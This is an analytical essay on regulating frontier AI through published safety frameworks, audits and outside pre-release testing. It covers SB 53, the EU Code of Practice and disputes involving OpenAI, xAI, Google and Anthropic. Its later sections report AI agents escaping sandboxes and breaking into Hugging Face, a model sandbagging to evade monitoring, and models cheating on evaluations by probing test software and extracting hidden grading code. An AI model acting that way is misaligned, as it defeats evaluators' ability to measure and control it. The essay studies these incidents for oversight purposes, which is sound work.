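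Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation, which requires a company to analyse its own hazards, plan how to control them and, usually, carry out the plan. This approach relies on the company knowing its operations better than the regulator does. Frontier AI seems to fit this case, since catastrophes are too rare to count and training methods change too fast for a legislature to prescribe them. Laws that require companies to write and follow their own safety frameworks are management-based rules.

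Whether a duty to plan is enough depends on what the company stands to gain. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and expects no gain otherwise. Planning is worth $100,000 to the company, so it will plan without being required to if the work costs less than that. If planning costs more, the government may need only to require the plan, because the company will carry out any profitable changes it finds. Massachusetts relied on this incentive when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to follow the plans. About 80 percent of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some projects. The state credits the law with part of a 41 percent drop in toxic chemical use during the 1990s, although several neighbouring states without such a law also cut their toxic emissions faster than the national average.

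Safety measures that delay an AI release rarely pay for themselves in this way, so a duty to plan would not be enough. Enforcing the plan also gives companies a reason to avoid discovering anything expensive. For example, a developer that must halt a release whenever its own tests reveal a danger has a reason to test lightly. Coglianese and Lazer therefore conclude that, in such cases, the government must be able to judge both the quality of the analysis and whether the company acted on it.

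In 2000 and 2001, American meat regulators reviewed 47 plants in depth, less than 1 percent of those they inspected, and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet salmonella had become 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the type of meat, since the planning rules took effect. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that the rules caused the improvement, but it shows that a high rate of breaches can coexist with progress towards the goal.

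The inspectors stationed in the plants could check whether a company followed its plan but not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years. For fish processors, Canada's better-funded regulator approved plans before companies used them, while its American counterpart reviewed them only afterwards. An AI regulator would have only about a dozen frontier developers to supervise, so it could approve every safety framework in advance if it could hire people able to judge their quality.

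## Following a published safety framework, and auditing whether it was followed

Under California's SB 53, each large developer must write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it. No regulator approves the framework in advance. The attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks its own rules or misleads the public about keeping them. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

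### If-then commitments

Most frameworks contain if-then commitments. In general, a company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay releasing or developing the model if they aren't ready. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a primer on these commitments in 2024.

The primer's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire, or "if" part, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" part requires the company to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. A company that can't do both must not release the model, or even keep a copy,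 until it can. In practice, it would have to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still sign a promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model is dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects to need the safeguards then, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive expects to do little more than run the tests.

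Those tests are the hard part. A trial with novices, like the one in the made-up bioweapon clause, is slow and expensive, so companies mostly use quick tests that are easier than the real task. If a model does badly on biology questions, even though the testers tried hard to bring out its abilities, it would probably make a poor weapons adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence that it would make a good one, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work.

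OpenAI met this limit with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. OpenAI considered those passes necessary but not sufficient for "High" cyber capability, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. This is how a cautious company should use a tripwire, although a dispute followed over which safeguards the High label required of OpenAI.

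### What has to be true for a framework to serve the goal

Suppose a company publishes a framework and, as far as anyone can tell, follows it. Outsiders can conclude that it isn't releasing dangerous models only if four other things are true:

- The rules are good enough that a company following them would not release a dangerous model.
- The rules are specific enough for a company to break them.
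- The company can't loosen the rules whenever they become inconvenient.
- Somebody outside finds out when the company breaks them.

A failure in any one of these is enough to let a company release a dangerous model. The company could have excellent rules and delete them the week before a release, or it could spend years keeping a rule that never forbade anything.

### Whether the rules are good enough

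In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They recorded the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent.

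| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The gap between 18 and 54 is stronger evidence than the low absolute scores. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, and they concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But no company can call a practice impossible when a rival has already promised it. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can improve without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

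The scores reflect whether companies made each commitment in writing, not how good the commitment was. They don't show whether a company follows its framework or how careful it is in practice.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can work out whether a company's tripwires are strict enough.

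SB 53 does not make up for this. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that a large developer could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The company would look foolish, but it would be following its framework. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter because companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

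The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a reasonable case for California's approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher reports his argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for a newsletter of the watchdog group the Midas Project, and agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules. She proposes a model from accounting instead. In the United States, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so no listed company writes the rules that its own auditor applies. Nobody has yet built an equivalent body for AI.

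### Whether a company can break them

Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. "As appropriate" also appears in the Seoul commitments. If a company promises to invite outside evaluators "as appropriate" and invites none, it can say that none were appropriate. No evidence could show a breach, so auditing that clause would be pointless.

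Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If every developer accepts whatever risk its rivals accept, they can all become less careful together without any of them breaking a rule.

Outsiders can check a numerical limit against a model's test score. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which had scored 49 percent.

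Outsiders could spot the first discrepancy within days because xAI had committed to a named test and a numerical limit. They could also see that the limit was weak, since it allows a model that lies in 49 percent of cases. The later score may be a coincidence, or xAI may have adjusted the model until it passed, which publishing a limit gives companies a reason to do.

A safety commitment can sound precise and still leave room for argument. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, and Deep Think's score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google said that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations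 applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google's promise didn't say how large an increase is "material", or how outsiders could tell which model was running.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project made the most serious allegation under SB 53 so far. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers, sabotages research or hides its abilities, once a model reaches High in cybersecurity and the company uses it widely in its own work. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex as High without those safeguards, and argued that this broke a commitment that California law had made binding (Nolan, 2026,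 *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High model needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions of the framework.

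The note counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because a company trying to hide a breach would not have drawn attention to the clause on release day. But the same document weakens the defence, because in it OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it said this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report. So OpenAI exempted itself from a safeguard because a model lacked an ability that OpenAI could not measure well.

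Others who read the framework, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, didn't find it ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty or ruling over the release has become public. The two sides therefore still disagree, as they did in February, about the meaning of a text that one of them wrote and can rewrite.

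The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework has a higher level, "Critical", at which OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Calvin, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and other experts thought the agents appeared to have reached this level. When asked, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

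Even Johnston saw room for doubt, because the Critical threshold covers models that find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. The attack weakened OpenAI's earlier defence as it applies to newer models, since agents that work for days without human help seem to have long-range autonomy. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different model.

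### Whether the company can loosen them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the best-known set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a danger threshold and Anthropic lacked the matching safeguards, the company would pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

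Outsiders can more easily check whether Anthropic has published a roadmap or a report than whether it kept the old pledge, because Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. But neither document commits the company to hold back a model. This is like keeping the duty to test and file in the bioweapon clause above but removing the sentence that forbids release.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as writing that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to those capabilities could trigger a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky didn't believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while its competitors were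 "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's argument is a good one, and it fits Coglianese and Lazer's analysis of why companies avoid expensive discoveries. But the same pressure could equally justify taking the judgement away from the company and keeping the pause. Critics had predicted the change. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that cut their returns. Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. The critics and Kaplan nearly agree on this, but they disagree about what a company should do until a rule binds everyone.

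The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

SB 53 makes such changes visible but doesn't prevent them. The attorney general can't refuse a change, and the law sets no minimum that a new version must meet. ARI notes that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The 30-day deadline runs from the change, so a developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Legislators could close this gap by delaying a loosened rule until some weeks after it is published, much as New START made a country wait three months before it could leave.

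The duty to justify changes is still useful. Stelling and colleagues complain that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. A company may have good reason to drop a test, such as discovering that it is worthless, and a law that barred all changes would stop companies from promising anything experimental.

The law also covers less than it seems to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic changed nothing California could enforce when it dropped the pause pledge from the voluntary policy two months later.

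A company's lawyers would understandably want two documents. If a law punishes companies for breaking their published safety promises but lets those promises be empty, every company has a reason to promise less. A developer that promises ten safeguards and delivers nine has broken the law, while one that promises two and delivers both has not, although the first is probably safer.

### Whether anybody finds out

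SB 53 has no routine check on whether companies follow their frameworks. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, which would limit it to fairly egregious cases. The disputes over xAI, Google and GPT-5.3-Codex fit this pattern. In each, outsiders started from something the company had made public, such as a test score or a note in a system card. If a company had skipped an internal security review or ignored its own safety advisers, outsiders would have had no such clue.

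The Hugging Face attack shows how much can happen before the public learns of an incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. KQED explains that California requires developers to report only safety incidents that kill or injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

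OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the proposal might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Even if it does, the amendment would make companies create records of the events that outsiders have been least able to see.

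Penalties matter too, because a company that expects to be caught may decide that the fine is worth paying. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, in about 26 minutes.

### What an audit adds

A compliance audit can find breaches that would otherwise go undiscovered. An independent reviewer looks inside the company and reports whether it did what its framework or the law requires. In the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could read the records of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that OpenAI's framework gives a role in judging a model's abilities. The auditor could then see something the public argument about the word "ambiguous" can't settle, which is whether OpenAI's staff had always understood the safeguard to depend on long-range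 autonomy or adopted that reading after learning that the model would be rated High.

An auditor may have the authority to check whether a company followed its safety rules, but not to judge whether those rules are good enough, which is harder. Suppose developers want to release 100 dangerous models, their rules would stop 40 of them if followed, and companies follow the rules 80 percent of the time. The rules then stop 32 models. A compliance audit that made every company follow its rules would raise this to 40. Better rules, able to stop 80 models, would stop 64 even without the audit.

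| Rules, if followed, would stop | Companies follow them | Dangerous models stopped | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 80% of the time | 32 | 68% |
| 40 of 100 | always (perfect audit) | 40 | 60% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% of the time | 64 | 36% |
| 80 of 100 | always (perfect audit) | 80 | 20% |

These made-up figures make the unaudited strict rules look too good, because strict rules cost more to follow and companies would probably break them more often. If companies followed the strict rules only half the time, those rules would stop 40 models, no more than weak rules would under a perfect audit. Audits therefore become more valuable as the rules improve, and an audit of empty rules mostly provides reassurance. Gallagher makes this point about Anthropic's compliance framework, which she expects would pass an audit because the company wrote it to be easy to follow.

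In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined having outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework. They think such reviews would make companies follow their frameworks more closely and would reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks include expense, embarrassment and the risk that secrets leak through the reviewer. A company would still have to choose, among other things, who reviews it, what evidence the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, what the public learns and whether a bad finding affects a release. If a commitment says only "third-party review", a company could satisfy it by hiring a friendly consultant, sharing selected documents and getting the findings in a private letter.

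To make such differences visible, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time with limited access, roughly as outside testers do today. Level 4 is continuous checking that would withstand a company's deliberate attempts to deceive the auditors and be strong enough to support a treaty between governments. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

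The audit level matters because a level 1 auditor can catch a company that forgot to run a test, but will probably miss one that ran the test three times and handed over the best result. Catching the second company requires access to original records and staff, which is one reason to let assessors work inside the company. If a drafter writes only "independent audit", the auditor and the company paying for the audit will settle the level themselves.

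### The audits in Illinois and the White House Accord

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can demand unredacted records, which provide much more information than a selected set of documents, but has to report only whether the developer substantially complied.

This wording mostly addresses whether the rules were followed. An auditor could object that a framework left out a required topic, but would have little basis for objecting that a danger threshold is too high. To apply the word "substantially", the auditor would also have to decide how many small breaches add up to a large one. If Illinois auditors had examined the GPT-5.3-Codex case, they would have had to choose between OpenAI's reading and the Midas Project's before they could judge compliance.

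An annual audit can also come too late to prevent a breach. A developer that breaks its framework in February may not hear from the auditor until the following winter, after it has released several newer models. The prospect of an audit may still deter the developer from breaking its framework, particularly if the public can read the result.

Signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors, who could start work a year before the Illinois duty begins. But the Accord's other main promise is internal controls, which are each company's own procedures. Unless the signatories agree on a common standard, six auditors could each check a different company against its own procedures, and a company with very modest controls could get the cleanest report.

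### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests.

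California's two claims against OpenAI rest on older, more general law, not on a law that requires companies to follow their safety frameworks. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the state must persuade the court that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

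These grounds let the state challenge more conduct than a duty to follow a published framework would. A misleading blog post can support an unfair-competition claim even if it isn't in a framework, and a nuisance claim doesn't depend on what the company promised, so the company can't avoid one by promising less. The outcomes are uncertain, though, because a judge has to weigh harm against social value with no AI safety rule as a guide.

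The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The state's other requests could cost OpenAI far more. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

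OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*; Associated Press). No court has ruled on the claims.

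The two sides also disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been. The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. To prove that OpenAI broke its own policies, the state will need to show what those policies required and what staff did in the weeks before the attack. Without an earlier audit, its lawyers have to reconstruct both from records OpenAI holds.

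## Testing by outsiders before release

Unlike a compliance audit, external testing examines the model itself. Testers from outside the developer usually work through a remote connection, before the model is released. Their results can give the public evidence of danger that does not come from the company that wants to sell the model.

A clause that only requires "independent testing before release" specifies very little, as does a promise of "third-party review". Drafters have to settle seven points, including what happens after a bad result, which most existing clauses leave out.

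| Point to settle | Wording that is easy to satisfy | Wording that binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | "A third party" | An evaluator with no financial ties to the company |
| Which version | "The model" | The version for release, and the same model with its safeguards off |
| How long | "Before release" | At least 20 working days |
| What testers see | The public interface | The model's written reasoning and the company's own test results |
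| Elicitation | "Appropriate testing" | Tools and computing power that match a well-funded attacker's |
| Who publishes | The company approves the text | The testers publish, leaving out only dangerous details and trade secrets |
| A bad result | Nothing | No release until the testers have checked a fix |

### The EU rule and its two exceptions

The EU Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) settles more of these points than most texts. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. "Independent" means that the evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

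The company must give these evaluators adequate access, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests. Access includes, "as appropriate", the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Efforts to draw out the model's capabilities must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, since it could otherwise train its next model on the questions.

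Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a company can skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and the company must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The company makes this comparison itself. It would struggle to exempt a major new model, which would score higher. But the reference can be a model that was on the market before July 2025, so a company could exempt a new model by comparing it with one that no outsider ever tested.

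The other exception applies when a company searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A search made in good faith could fail because only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A search could also fail because the company offered terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The Code requires fair conditions for appointed evaluators but sets no terms for the search.

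The first draft of the rule named the EU's own AI Office as a possible tester, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but the final appendix gives the office no testing role. The think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a company had searched for an assessor for four weeks and failed to find one. The drafters adopted a similar rule but added the exemption for similarly safe models.

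After a bad result, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. An outside evaluator can therefore find a serious problem but have no say over the release. Companies that haven't signed the Code have even more freedom, because the AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, according to NPR.

### Agreements with government institutes

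In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

These agreements let officials test models before the public can use them, sometimes in classified settings. Companies frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The announcement doesn't list the models or the results. It describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", and doesn't mention any power to stop a release.

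The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a similar position and describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". Developers let it turn off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it often tests a more capable system than the public will get.

Axios reported in May that the Trump administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, which could have made a government test a condition of release. The White House Accord of September left the matter to the companies. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company might be able to keep the promise by hiring an auditor who never tests a model.

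### OpenAI's terms for testers

Companies' own promises tend to be looser than the Code. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote in a report on its members' practices that developers arrange outside assessments "where appropriate".

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. By default, testers get models that are ready for the public, but OpenAI gives some of them "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, when it thinks the test needs them. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

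One excerpt lets testers use their work for research if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. It also treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential, and defines a non-public model as one that OpenAI hasn't released to the general public by the proposed publication date. If testers found something so alarming that OpenAI shelved the model, their results would therefore stay confidential for longer than if OpenAI had released it. Shelving the model would protect the public, but outsiders could not learn from the test or judge whether OpenAI should still use the model internally.

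### From "outsiders tested it" to "it is not dangerous"

When a company announces that outsiders tested its model, it invites the public to conclude that the model is safe. The full argument looks something like this:

1. The testers examined a version at least as dangerous as the one people will use.
2. They looked for the dangers that matter.
3. They drew out as much of the model's ability as a determined attacker would.
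4. The model behaved in the tests as it would elsewhere.
5. They ran enough tests to expose rare failures.
6. If they had found serious danger, the company would have fixed or withheld the model, or the public would have heard about it.
7. Therefore, the released model is not dangerous.

If the six premises are independent, someone who is 90 percent confident in each should be only about 53 percent confident that all six are true (0.9^6). A false premise makes the test weaker evidence than it seemed, so people have to rely more on what they believed before, but it doesn't make the model dangerous.

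In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a task that involved getting around a safety check on orders of synthetic DNA. The version planned for release refused, while a "railfree" version, without filters or trained refusals, set a new record on the task, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A clause requiring outside testing would need to cover both versions to show whether the safeguards work and what the model could do if somebody stole it or defeated those safeguards.

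SecureBio had access to several versions during its assessment, and it reported on one that "was stated to be" representative of the launch candidate. So it relied on OpenAI to tell it which version the public would get. A duty to keep the tested version, like the one in the made-up bioweapon clause, would let a regulator check whether it matched the released one.

Testers also specialise, so even several good reports could miss a danger that none of the testers examined. SecureBio looks at biology, for example, and METR concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities rather than on whether its aims matched those of its developers.

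### How little a clean result proves

Suppose testers run a model 100 times and nothing dangerous happens. If the model's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 100 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)^100, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent, but not that it is zero.

This test would have a 99% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, but that failure would happen about 100 times in a million uses.

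| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Testers can do 30,000 runs when each one is a short question that a computer marks. A simulated cyberattack takes much longer, so they may run it only ten times.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. An attacker, however, searches for wording that works and then reuses it. A request that fails safely for nearly every ordinary user could succeed half the time for that attacker. Skilled testers can partly make up for this by attacking the model themselves, so 100 attempts by experts can reveal more than 100 random questions, but there is no simple formula for how much more.

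The strongest models no longer get the low scores on biology questions that can be reassuring, so developers have to rely more on safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four tests of biological knowledge. After OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations, SecureBio found that it refused 66 percent of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refused more than 90 percent. An obligation that covered only testing before release would not have required this later test.

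### When testers don't try hard enough

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public, shows why effort matters. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker can take over by completing 32 steps, beginning with basic reconnaissance. AISI estimated that this would take human experts about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

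If the true success rate was 30 percent, an evaluator who allowed only one attempt would have seen a failure 70 percent of the time. With four attempts, all four would have failed about a quarter of the time (0.7^4). With ten attempts, the evidence is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

AISI capped each test at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising when the model reached the cap, according to The Decoder, so the result shows what Mythos Preview could do within that cap, and an attacker with more money might get further. AISI has since found that raising the cap also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. A testing clause that doesn't set a cap lets the tester, or the company paying for the computing power, influence the result.

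A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The increase from the earlier version's 3 could be luck, because if the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still do at least that much better nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it probably was better. A test of the earlier version would therefore have been out of date within weeks, even though the model's name had not changed.

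### Models that recognise or cheat on tests

A model might do worse on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade their monitoring. This doesn't show that the model sandbags when nobody asks it to, but if it did, the company's monitoring might miss it.

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that because models are so aware of their situation, "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, is less worried. He told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for any very long-term goal. The two claims are compatible because Mallen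 was describing the motives of current models, while Selsam was concerned about whether tests could still reveal such motives if they appeared.

Cheating is more common, and it usually raises scores. *AISI's Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes using an automated monitor to search records of the institute's hacking tests for actions outside the rules. Every model examined sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

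In one case, AISI had set up a test incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and it knows of no cheating that it missed in its published figures. This takes time, and the institute warns that faster release schedules may not give outside evaluators enough.

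### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. It had better access than many testers get. OpenAI gave it the final version, a railfree version and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also sent a setup guide for Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

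The time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

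Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model solves problems as intended, but it may underestimate a model that might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overestimates what the model can do on real work, where there may be no hidden answer to find. A law banning the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours would have allowed this model under METR's usual method and blocked it under the other two.

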